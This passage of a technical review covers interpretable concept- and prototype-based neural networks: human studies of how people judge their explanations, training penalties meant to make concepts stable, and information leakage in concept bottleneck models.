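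Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. For ProtoTree, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the researchers compared people's average ratings with the rank the network gave each of its ten prototypes. Rank 1 is the most similar, so perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. They found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, which they interpret as a gap between human and model similarity. This evidence is weaker than the ProtoTree result because, with only ten ranks to compare, even moderate agreement can easily miss significance.

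### Good pictures and poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE because people may disagree about what each point on a rating scale means, the rectangles around prototypes can include areas the network ignored, and HIVE hid the similarity scores the network uses. They compared six prototype networks and ACE, all with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of cats and dogs. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a variant of ProtoPNet trained to learn more distinct prototypes. They outlined the most strongly activated area instead of drawing rectangles.

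Participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the one that better showed an identifying part of the subject. In another version they could also answer "both" or "none", which gives the share of prototypes they found acceptable. In a similar test, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. Finally, they guessed the network's prediction from its ten most active prototypes.

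| Method | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | – |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

People found most prototypes acceptable as pictures, but they judged fewer than half of each method's matches to be similar. This is a serious problem for networks whose explanation is "this looks like that". ProtoTree is the clearest case, since people accepted 90 percent of its prototypes but only 35 percent of its matches.

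Davoodi and colleagues point out that a network can be accurate as long as each image is closer to the right class's prototypes than to any others, even if the matches aren't close. TesNet reached about 88 percent accuracy on the cats and dogs with just one prototype per class, but those prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched.

The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence about the prototypes than they seem, because participants could get them without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a relative confidence, so a participant could choose the class number that appeared most often near the top of the list. The score fell to 49 percent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes. In HIVE, where people had to judge the similarities themselves, they identified ProtoPNet's answer only 54.5 percent of the time.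 The two results suggest that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence but often can't see why it counts something as evidence.

The guessing test also left out photographs for which the ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the network's prediction. On the bird data, ProtoPool made the same decision with its top ten prototypes as with all 202 in only 12 percent of cases, and with 100 prototypes in only 39 percent.

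### How many concepts can people handle?

An explanation that needs 100 prototypes would be of little use to most people. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how people cope with much shorter ones. Its explanations were weighted sums of named concepts, a form that concept bottleneck models can also use. One explanation for "bedroom" added 4.2 for a bed, subtracted 1.5 for a coffee table, and included 35 more concepts.

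The study had 125 Mechanical Turk participants in four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present in a photograph, and chose which of four scene classes the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
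| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is the accuracy of the class that scored highest given the concepts people marked. The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts would lead to the model's output, so the errors came from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Concepts had little or no advantage over example images. With about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, the small difference could easily be due to chance.

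Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts. This limit mainly reflects effort and preference, because people predicted the output equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. When they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how accurate each explanation was, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 percent chose 64. The concepts in this study had names, which a SENN's concepts lack.

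### Recent studies and the lack of experts

The most detailed recent study, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), compares three ways of learning visual concepts. Its own method learns 1,024 concepts from DINOv2 features without class labels and assigns every image patch to exactly one concept. The other two are PIP-Net and CFM, which learns concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them using a list of words. All three displayed each concept as several of its best-matching patches.

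For some concepts, 120 participants rated how consistently the patches showed the same feature. For others, they saw a new image with four marked regions and chose the one that belonged to the concept, or "none of the above". They chose correctly 69 percent of the time with DisParQ, 60 percent with PIP-Net and 52 percent with CFM. The researchers set chance at 25 percent, which is slightly high because there were five options. DisParQ's concepts can't overlap, which may have made its four regions easier to tell apart. The study used only seven concepts per method on each of three datasets, so a different set of concepts could change the results for a single dataset considerably.

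*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Davoodi and colleagues' approach to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Participants preferred prototypes learned from unlabelled recordings to those learned directly from diagnostic labels. This makes sense if training with labels favours whatever separates the diagnoses, while training without them favours patterns that recur across recordings.

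*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result about trust than HIVE. Two groups of 25 people judged how an agent driving a simulated racing car would behave in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail, without raising their reported confidence in it. For some of the agent's actions, participants slightly preferred hand-picked prototypes. There is less work on text, but one human study examines the concept library of Steerling, a language model with built-in concepts.

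This research has rarely involved experts. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images in three rounds. They had no help in the first round, saw the estimates of a model built on ProtoPNet in the second, and could also read the model's explanations in the third. Because the explanations were added last, their effect can be measured separately from that of the predictions.

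Even if clinicians do better with an explanation, it may not be faithful to the model. The survey found no study that tested both whether a prototype responds to the region it highlights and whether removing the prototype changes the prediction.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what participants already know. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues avoided birds and asked 15 people to guess which of ten everyday ImageNet classes a set of prototypes belonged to. They were right 98 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 percent for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet also did better in HIVE, but both scores were much lower there. A picture of a ski is enough to pick out "snowmobile" from ten classes, while a brown wing doesn't help much in choosing between similar birds. A few good prototypes can be enough to guess correctly, since the same participants found only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's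 prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class.

Showing people the class names can even reverse the ranking of explanation methods. In the early version of HIVE, participants who didn't see the names chose the correct class more often with BagNet than with GradCAM (42.0 against 27.8 percent). Those who saw the names did better with GradCAM (45.4 against 32.0 percent). The kind of explanation people need may depend on whether they know what they are looking for.

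A comparison of methods can also come out differently depending on whether people rate the concepts or use them in a task. On PartImageNet, participants in Pardyl and colleagues' study rated the concepts of all three methods as similarly inconsistent, but chose the right region 69 percent of the time with DisParQ and only 53 percent with PIP-Net. On the bird data, they rated DisParQ's concepts as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but chose the right region about equally often with both (65 and 64 percent).

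Poor presentation is a plausible reason why people struggle with prototype explanations, but the evidence so far is indirect. Nauta and Seifert expect people to predict outputs better if they see several patches per prototype instead of one, and if the software marks the relevant pixels more precisely. Several patches can show whether a prototype represents colour or shape. Pardyl and colleagues always showed several patches, so their study didn't measure how much this helped. Davoodi and colleagues drew more precise outlines, and people still rejected most of the matches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues inspected prototypes themselves using a method that traces scores back to pixels, and found the pictures more precise but not always easier to understand.

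A direct test would use one trained network and randomly assign participants to see one patch or several for each concept, with either rectangles or traced pixels. If seeing several patches helped people predict the output, presentation would be part of the problem. If the patches for a concept showed a mixture of heads, wings and branches, the concept itself would be poor, and better presentation would only make that easier to see.

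### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Davoodi and colleagues tested five designs that also have automatic part-consistency scores from Huang and colleagues. TesNet ranked first both on part consistency and on how acceptable people found its prototypes, but the other four designs ranked in reverse order on the two measures. ProtoTree, for example, had the lowest part consistency but the second most acceptable prototypes. The two measures can differ because a single picture can clearly show a beak even if the prototype matches wings and branches elsewhere. The question about similar matches is closer to what part consistency measures, and its ranking agrees somewhat better with the automatic one, with a rank correlation of 0.5. Five designs are too few to conclude much from this, and the two studies used different backbones and datasets.

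Pardyl and colleagues offer a better comparison because they report automatic scores and human results for the same three methods. The table gives purity for birds, and consistency and locality for PartImageNet. Consistency measures whether a concept covers the same part in every image, and locality measures whether it covers just one part.

| Method | Birds: people choose the right region | Birds: purity | PartImageNet: people choose the right region | PartImageNet: consistency | PartImageNet: locality |
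|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 54.5% | 69.3% | 16.3% | 36.4% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 37.3% | 53.2% | 10.2% | 30.5% |
| CFM | 50.0% | 16.1% | 48.6% | 12.4% | 22.9% |

PIP-Net's automatic scores are for its concepts before training with class labels, but the rankings are the same after that training. On birds, the networks rank in the same order by purity as by how often people chose correctly, although people did almost equally well with DisParQ and PIP-Net, whose purity differs by 17 points. On PartImageNet, CFM has a better consistency score than PIP-Net, but people did slightly better with PIP-Net, which has the better locality score. Kim and colleagues found that automatic scores were also poor predictors of how well people did with GradCAM's heatmaps. Automatic scores can help developers discard bad concepts with little effort, but a difference of a few points is not evidence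 that people will understand one network better than another.

None of these studies showed people explanations from the same network trained several times. One method might therefore have outperformed another partly because of a favorable random seed, and nobody has measured whether people notice when retraining changes the concepts. A simulation task could test whether people's understanding carries over to a retrained network. Participants would learn to predict one network's outputs from its explanations, then try to do the same for a network trained from another seed. If they had to relearn the task, their understanding would apply only to the first network, even if its concepts had seemed clear.

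## Training penalties meant to make concepts stable

Developers can try to make a network more stable by adding a regulariser, a term in the training loss that grows when something that should stay the same changes. SENN's robustness loss is one example, but it stabilises the relevance weights and still lets the concept values change abruptly. Later regularisers act on the concepts themselves, on where a prototype matches, on the angles between prototypes, or on what a network marks when it is given its own explanation.

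### The same concepts for an altered image

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked concept bottleneck models by searching for faint changes to an image that alter the predicted concepts but not the final answer. One attack erases concepts the network had found, and another introduces concepts that aren't there. On a knee X-ray, for example, an attacker could make the network predict a large bone spur without changing the predicted severity grade.

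Their defence runs a similar search during training. Starting from a training image, it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that makes the concept predictions worse:

x̃ ← x̃ + ε · sign(∇l(g(x̃), c))

Here g predicts the concepts, c is the list of correct concept labels, l measures the error and ε is the step size. The network then trains on the loss

γL_Y + λL_C + αL_adv, with L_adv = l(g(x̃), c)

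L_Y is the error in the final answer, L_C is the concept error on the original image, and L_adv is the concept error on the altered one. Including L_adv trains the network to name the correct concepts even in the worst nearby version of the image. The best results came from training only the concept part for the first half, then the whole network at a lower learning rate. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix computes L_adv from the final answer instead of the concepts, so it's unclear which version produced the results.

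The table compares this training with the ordinary method of learning concepts and answers together. The errors for X-rays are root mean square errors in the severity grade.

| Data | Concepts erased, ordinary | Concepts erased, adversarial | Answer error, ordinary | Answer error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67% | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| Birds | 66% | 23% | 19% | 28% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.45 |

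The defence clearly works against these attacks, but with it the bird network made almost 50 percent more mistakes, and its concept error rose from 13 to 18 percent. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors with and without the defence as similar. The defence also protected the bird network less well against introduced concepts, which fell only from 33 to 23 percent of the original number. Because the attacks in the test resemble the search used in training, a different search might succeed more often.

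This method needs concept labels, because c determines what the network should output for the altered image. SENN has no such labels. We could instead penalise the distance between h(x) and h(x̃), but an encoder that gives every image the same concept values would reduce that penalty to zero.

PIP-Net has to deal with the same problem. During training it receives two altered versions of a photograph, lined up so that each position shows the same part of the scene in both. At each position, the softmax produces two lists of prototype shares, z′ and z″, each adding up to 1. The alignment loss is the average over positions of

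−log(z′ · z″)

With two prototypes, the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If the second list were (0.1, 0.9), the product would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.71. But the loss is zero if every patch of every image gets the same prototype, so PIP-Net adds a second term that is lower when each prototype appears somewhere in every batch of training images.

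The alignment loss may explain PIP-Net's high stability score in the 2026 comparison by Carretero and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't isolate the loss's effect. PIP-Net was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same type of backbone on birds (84.3 against 84.2 percent), but 4.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. These accuracy results also reflect PIP-Net's whole design, not the alignment loss alone.

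### The same concepts in photographs and drawings

A network trained mostly on photographs may learn concepts that don't carry over to drawings of the same objects. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) extends SENN to learn concepts that work across several such types of image, or domains. The method assumes many labelled images from one domain and a few from another.

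One of their additions is a contrastive loss. It compares an image's concept values e with those of an altered version of the same image, e⁺, and of altered versions of other images, e⁻:

L_ssl = −log( exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) )

Here s measures similarity, and τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. If an image's concepts have a similarity of 0.9 to those of its altered version and 0.1 and 0.3 to those of two other images, the loss is −0.69. If the alteration changes the concepts enough to lower the 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.11. An encoder that gives every image the same concept values has a similarity of 1 everywhere and a loss of 0.69, so this penalty discourages collapse without a separate term.

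To ground the concepts, the method also keeps for each class a running weighted average of the concept values of sample images from both domains. It penalises the distance between each image's concept values and the average for its class. A further term is meant to bring images of the same class and domain closer together.

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect by "fidelity", the number of concepts that two images of the same class share divided by the number that appear in either. On the object datasets, fidelity averaged 0.21 to 0.31 for SENN, depending on the domain, and 0.39 to 0.54 for their extended network without the new penalties. Grounding raised it to between 0.47 and 0.70. Adding the contrastive loss, the penalty designed to keep concepts the same when an image is altered, then changed no average by more than 0.02.

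The contrastive loss improved accuracy. When a network trained mostly on artworks was tested on clip art, grounding raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.2 percent, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 58.7 percent. In a few other pairs of domains, the full method was one or two points worse than an ordinary network. The comparison with rival methods calls for some caution, because one concept-based rival has exactly the same accuracy as the ordinary network in all twelve pairs of domains on the same dataset, which would be very unlikely for two separately trained models.

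The higher fidelity is also ambiguous. These networks have as many concepts as classes, and grounding pulls all images of a class towards a single point, so the easiest way to satisfy it is to make each concept a copy of a class label. Every pair of images from the same class would then share all its concepts, but the explanation "this is an alarm clock because it has the alarm-clock concept" would be useless. Sinha and colleagues show more informative concepts, such as one that responds to round faces on both alarm clocks and rotary telephones, but the fidelity score can't distinguish these from class labels.

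### The same part of the object

Huang and colleagues tried to keep each prototype matched to one part of a bird. They argue that a prototype can shift to other parts for two reasons, and their EvalProtoPNet includes a fix for each.

The first reason is that the deep layers of a network lose track of where things are, while the early layers still respond to small regions. The remedy is a loss that makes the deep map copy the early map's pattern of similarities. Let t_ij be the cosine similarity between positions i and j within one feature map. With Z positions, the loss is

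L_align = (1/Z²) Σ max(|t_ij(deep) − t_ij(shallow)| − γ, 0)

If a head and a wing have a similarity of 0.3 in the shallow map and 0.9 in the deep one, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum with the chosen γ of 0.1. A difference of less than 0.1 adds nothing. Training changes only the deep map to reduce this loss, so it can't reduce the loss by making the early layers as blurred as the deep ones.

The other reason lies in ProtoPNet's last layer, where a strong match with one species' prototype counts against all the others. The wings of a chipping sparrow and a field sparrow look almost the same. A prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing is therefore supposed to match one and ignore the other, which pushes it away from the wing altogether. Score aggregation removes this conflict by computing each species' score only from its own prototypes:

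score of class k = Σ w̃_j g_j(x)

Here g_j(x) is the similarity score of prototype j, and the weights w̃_j are positive and add up to 1 within each class. In the earlier example, the clay-colored sparrow would no longer lose points for resembling the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

The table shows what each step adds with a ResNet-34 backbone.

| Network | Part consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
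| Original ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| With score aggregation | 67.5% | 69.9% | 83.6% |
| With feature alignment as well | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Neither remedy lowers accuracy. Across five backbones, score aggregation raised part consistency by 6 to 15 points, and feature alignment added another 2 to 6. But the largest gain in the table came before either was added, from a revised ProtoPNet with a different similarity measure, a penalty on similar prototypes and new training settings. Huang and colleagues made these changes together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

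It is also unclear whether feature alignment works for the reason given. The loss raised the similarity between deep and shallow patterns from 12.4 to 70.8 percent with ResNet-34, but only from 9.8 to 30.5 percent with VGG-19. If this were the whole mechanism, VGG-19 should have benefited least, but it had the largest gain in part consistency of the five backbones.

Score aggregation makes prototypes from different classes more alike, which the scores don't measure. With ResNet-34, the average number of very similar prototypes that a prototype has in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5. The method is designed to do this, since similar wings should have similar prototypes. But a wing prototype that fits both sparrows gives a user little reason to prefer one species over the other, even if it reliably stays on the wing.

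### Prototypes at right angles

The penalty on similar prototypes in the revised ProtoPNet targets repetition. If the rows of the matrix Pᵏ are the prototypes of class k, the penalty is

L_ortho = Σ ‖Pᵏ(Pᵏ)ᵀ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the classes. The product contains the similarity of every pair of prototypes, and the penalty is zero if each prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. TesNet uses the same idea on a larger scale, with penalties that shape each class's region of latent space. Its high part consistency isn't clear evidence for these penalties, because it too differs from ProtoPNet in several ways.

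Making prototypes perpendicular doesn't determine which concepts a network learns, because two perpendicular prototypes stay perpendicular when we rotate them together. The penalty can rule out five copies of a neck, but it is the same for "head" and "wing" as for two perpendicular blends of them.

Carretero and colleagues' OPAL replaces the penalty with a fixed arrangement of prototypes. Each class has five prototypes, each a separate axis of the output space, so they are at right angles from the start and training can't move them. At every position, the network applies a softmax across all the prototypes, so a higher value for one lowers the others. It then keeps each prototype's highest value across positions, scales the list of these values to length 1, and picks the class whose anchor is nearest. A class's anchor is the point where its five prototypes are equally active and all others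 are zero.

The anchor discourages a network from relying on a single prototype. The distance to the anchor is 0 if all five prototypes are equally active and no others are, and about 1.05 if only one is active. But five prototypes can be equally active at the same spot. Without the competition, but with the axes still fixed, the collapse that Carretero and colleagues measured on the bird data also occurred on their four other datasets, with average scores between 72 and 94 percent. With the competition, the score was below 5 percent on all five datasets. The right angles alone are therefore not enough to keep prototypes in different places, but adding competition between them is.

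The version of OPAL that lost part consistency and stability but hardly any accuracy kept its right angles and lacked only the competition and the selection of the highest value. For the right angles, Carretero and colleagues report only the effect on accuracy, which rose by an average of 4.1 points when they added the fixed anchors to otherwise identical networks. They did not include the complete network without the anchors in this comparison.

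On average, OPAL's final layers have only 2.4 percent as many parameters as the backbone and need only 0.5 percent as much computation. OPAL's accuracy on birds was 85.6 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for an ordinary network with the same backbone. But when it forced apart ten prototypes per class instead of five, a few began to match background, probably because a bird has a limited number of distinctive parts.

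The fixed axes set only the coordinates, so different training runs can still learn different prototypes. All five prototypes of a class have the same role in its anchor, so the first could match the head in one run and the wing in another. That reordering would be harmless, but the anchor also doesn't prevent a run from learning the tail and the beak instead.

### The same explanation on a second pass

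For self-explaining graph networks, Tai and colleagues turned self-consistency into a training objective. They first train the network normally. They then freeze the encoder, the part that turns the graph into latent representations, and fine-tune the parts that select the explanation and make the prediction. The added loss is the difference between the explanations from the first pass and from the second, in which the first set of scores scales the edges:

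L_SC = |G_s⁽¹⁾ − G_s⁽²⁾|

The later paper by Tai and colleagues reports how this worked for several designs. The table gives averages for the MUTAGENICITY molecules and shows how much the average edge score varied across training seeds.

| Network | Annotated edges ranked higher | Average edge score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 98.1% | 20.5 ± 4.8% | 89.5% |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 9.6 ± 1.5% | 91.2% |
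| GSAT | 99.0% | 44.4 ± 6.1% | 92.4% |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 99.4% | 47.1 ± 1.4% | 93.5% |
| GAT | 91.7% | 88.7 ± 8.8% | 93.0% |
| GAT, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 99.99 ± 0.02% | 93.7% |

SMGNN and GSAT improved on every measure except that GSAT marked slightly more of each molecule. GAT met the objective trivially, by marking practically every edge as fully important. Its second pass therefore received the same graph as the first and produced the same explanation. This made the new loss almost zero, and the prediction from the explanation always matched the prediction from the full graph. Accuracy also rose slightly, but a chemist learns nothing from an explanation that marks the whole molecule. With a conciseness penalty, which GAT normally lacks, its average edge score fell to 9.6 percent and it ranked the annotated edges as well as SMGNN did.

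Self-denoising, which Tai and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the same second pass but doesn't retrain the network. It lowers the score of each edge according to how much that score changed:

m̃ = max(0, (1 − ηΔs)m)

Here m is the score from the first pass, Δs is the absolute difference between the two passes, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one bond scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while another scores 0.90 and then 0.40. With η = 1, the results are:

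| Bond | First pass, m | Second pass | Δs | Corrected score, m̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 |
| Unstable | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450 |

The unstable bond drops from first place to second. Any η above about 0.23 would reverse the order here, and at η = 2 or more the unstable bond's score would be zero. Tai and colleagues recommend a default of 0.5 or 1. Too high a value suppresses useful edges, since even important ones can change a little between passes.

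Self-denoising improved the ranking of annotated edges for all four designs on all four datasets with their main type of graph encoder. The largest gain was for GAT on BENZENE, from 83.5 to 87.4 percent. Many other gains were small, partly because the original rankings were already close to perfect. The average edge score also fell, but the formula can only lower scores, so this isn't separate evidence of better explanations. Accuracy changed little at first, and it was at least as high as before in all 16 cases after the researchers retrained the final classifier on the corrected explanations for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

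The method's main attraction is that it adds only about 4 to 6 percent to the computing time, compared with about 400 percent for an explanation ensemble of five networks. The two methods also work well together, which suggests that they remove partly different errors. Self-denoising misses an unneeded edge that gets the same high score twice, but another training run might not give that edge a high score.

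Self-denoising also relies on important edges having stable scores, which an overly strong conciseness penalty can undermine. Suppose a prediction needs five edges with scores of about 0.9, for a total of 4.5, but the penalty limits the total to 3. The network can't give all five edges a high score, so some of their scores may start to depend on the edges' surroundings. This fits the results of Tai and colleagues for SMGNN under the strongest penalty, where the scores of important edges followed their surroundings even more closely than those of unimportant edges. Self-denoising would then lower the scores of edges that the prediction needs.

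### Which kind of stability the tests measured

The table compares what each method aims to keep stable with what researchers measured.

| Method | Stability targeted | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of concepts | Input stability | Input stability under attack | On birds, erased concepts fell from 66% to 23%, answer error rose from 19% to 28% |
| PIP-Net's alignment loss | Input stability | Input stability of the whole network | 89.7%, effect of the loss not isolated |
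| Contrastive loss | Input stability, across domains | Shared concepts within a class, accuracy in a new domain | Sharing almost unchanged, accuracy usually higher |
| Grounding | Same concepts across domains | Shared concepts within a class | From 0.39–0.54 to 0.47–0.70 on objects |
| Score aggregation | Part consistency | Part consistency, input stability | Up 14.6 and 3.6 points with ResNet-34 |
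| Feature alignment | Part consistency | Part consistency, input stability | Up a further 3.1 and 2.2 points |
| Orthogonality penalty | Distinct prototypes | Part consistency, input stability | Effect not isolated |
| OPAL's fixed axes | Distinct prototypes | Accuracy | Up 4.1 points on average |
| Self-consistency training | Self-consistency | Edge ranking, faithfulness, explanations from five runs | Better for most networks, GAT marked everything |
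| Self-denoising | Self-consistency | Edge ranking, faithfulness, accuracy | Ranking better in all 16 cases, faithfulness mixed |

Only self-consistency training was tested by comparing explanations from different training runs, in a case study of a few molecules with no overall score. Results on MUTAGENICITY offer some further support, since after fine-tuning SMGNN's average edge score varied about a third as much between runs as before, and GSAT's about a quarter as much. Most of the other studies also trained several networks, usually three or four, but used them to average the scores. Similar scores don't show that the runs learned the same concepts, because two runs can both have a part consistency of 70 percent even if one run's prototypes match heads and the other's match wings.

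Even a direct comparison between runs wouldn't be enough, as GAT's results show. Its average edge score varied by 8.8 points between seeds before fine-tuning and by only 0.02 points afterward. Every fine-tuned network marked everything, so the explanations were almost perfectly self-consistent and almost identical from run to run.

The other penalties have similar loopholes. A concept that never changes is perfectly stable under noise, and a concept that copies the class label is stable whenever the prediction is. The classification loss rules out making every concept constant, since the network couldn't then tell classes apart, but it doesn't penalise copies of the label. Training a decoder to rebuild the image from the concepts encourages the concepts to encode more than the label. Both SENN and its 2024 extension have such a decoder, but DiSENN's overlapping concepts show that reconstruction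 doesn't guarantee clear meanings.

Researchers can detect these shortcuts by measuring how much explanations differ when they should. For GAT, the average edge score was enough to reveal the problem. For the fidelity score of Sinha and colleagues, researchers could compare the overlap within a class with the overlap between classes. A within-class overlap of 0.64 is impressive if the overlap between alarm clocks and beds is 0.1, but not if it is 0.6. Even if the overlap between classes were low, the concepts could still be copies of the labels, so researchers would also need to check whether the concepts distinguish one alarm clock from another.

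## Fixing the concepts with human labels, from image classifiers to language models

None of these penalties specifies what a concept should mean, but labels can. If people have marked which training photographs show a black wing, a network can learn a "black wing" concept from those marks, and the concept has a name before training begins. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model works this way. Developers have since replaced the human labels with labels from other AI models, and in 2026 Guide Labs released a language model with more than 33,000 such concepts.

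### Two losses and three ways to train

The concept encoder and the label predictor, which computes the answer from the concept values alone, each have their own loss. In the form given by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the concept loss for an image with k concepts is

L_C = −(1/k) Σ log p(cⱼ | x)

where p(cⱼ | x) is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct label of concept j. Suppose a bird has a black wing but no red crown, and the encoder gives "black wing" 0.9 and "red crown" 0.2. The correct labels then have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the loss is (0.105 + 0.223)/2 = 0.164. The task loss, L_Y = −log p(y | x), applies the same formula to the final answer y.

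Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two:

- In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the label predictor learns separately from the true concept values. As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, the predictor receives the encoder's estimates only at test time.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, so it can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.
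- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C. With λ near 0 this is an ordinary network, and a very large λ makes it equivalent to sequential training.

Joint training had the lowest error on birds, at 19.9 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for independent and 24.3 percent for sequential training. On knee X-rays the three were close. But Sinha and colleagues credit sequential training with more robust concepts, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that joint training makes correcting concept values by hand less effective.

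Whichever method a developer chooses, the labels fix the names and order of the concepts. If the first output has to match the "black wing" labels, it will be the black-wing output for every random seed, because swapping it with "red crown" would greatly increase the concept loss. Someone comparing two training runs therefore doesn't have to work out which concepts correspond.

### What a concept score can hide

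A yes-or-no label gives much less information about a score's exact value. Suppose a network has to distinguish crows from blackbirds using only the concept "black wing". The two species are equally common and all the birds have black wings, so the concept's correct label is always "yes" and the concept should be useless for the task.

Now suppose the encoder scores every crow 0.7 for "black wing" and every blackbird 0.9. If we round the scores, the concept is 100 percent accurate. But the label predictor can use the unrounded scores to tell the species apart, a problem researchers call leakage. It can answer "crow" below 0.8 and "blackbird" above it and always be right. The explanation for each answer is that the bird has a black wing, which is true of both species and so doesn't explain the choice between them.

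Joint training favors leakage. If every score is close to 1, the concept loss is almost 0, but the predictor can only guess the species and its loss is log 2, or 0.69. With scores of 0.7 and 0.9, the task loss can be almost 0, while the concept loss is only (0.357 + 0.105)/2 = 0.23. The leaking network therefore has the lower total loss for any λ below about 3. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because the scores can move closer together and still be different. With 0.98 for crows and 0.999 for blackbirds, the concept loss is 0.011, and the leaking network has the lower total loss for any λ up to about 65.

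Leakage also spoils corrections. If an expert confirms that a crow's wing is black and raises the score from 0.7 to 1, the network changes its answer to "blackbird". Training with a different seed might have reversed the hidden code, giving crows 0.9 and blackbirds 0.7, with the same concept name, concept accuracy and task accuracy. The expert's correction would then change the network's answer for a blackbird to "crow".

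Two papers drew attention to leakage in 2021. Debole and colleagues cite one, by Mahinpei and colleagues, for the finding that even randomly generated concepts can preserve information about the answer. In the other, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one concept at a time and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the answer from that concept's true value. A model that uses the concept only for what it means should do no better than the oracle. The independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as the oracle, but the jointly trained one did better, so it had probably learned something about the answer beyond the concept.

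Separate training no longer rewards the encoder for leaking class information, but its scores can still differ between classes by accident. If crows tend to appear in darker photographs, the encoder may give their wing concepts lower scores, and a sequentially trained predictor can learn to use those scores to identify crows. An independently trained predictor can't learn this because it trains only on true concept values.

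### Putting a number on leakage

Recent measures mostly use mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. In the example, the true concept value gives 0 bits of information about the species because it is always "yes", while the score gives 1 bit because it determines which of two equally likely species the bird is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage in terms of how much more information the predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. Concepts can also leak into each other, as when a score for "black wing" reveals whether the crown is red.

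*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds for four designs, each trained once on automatically discovered concepts:

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that these richer representations tend to amplify leakage. The ECBM scores best on leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts carry no hidden information about the answer because the answer doesn't depend on them, so a low leakage score is useful only if the model uses its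 concepts to make the prediction. Each design was run with only one seed, so the smaller differences may also be noise.

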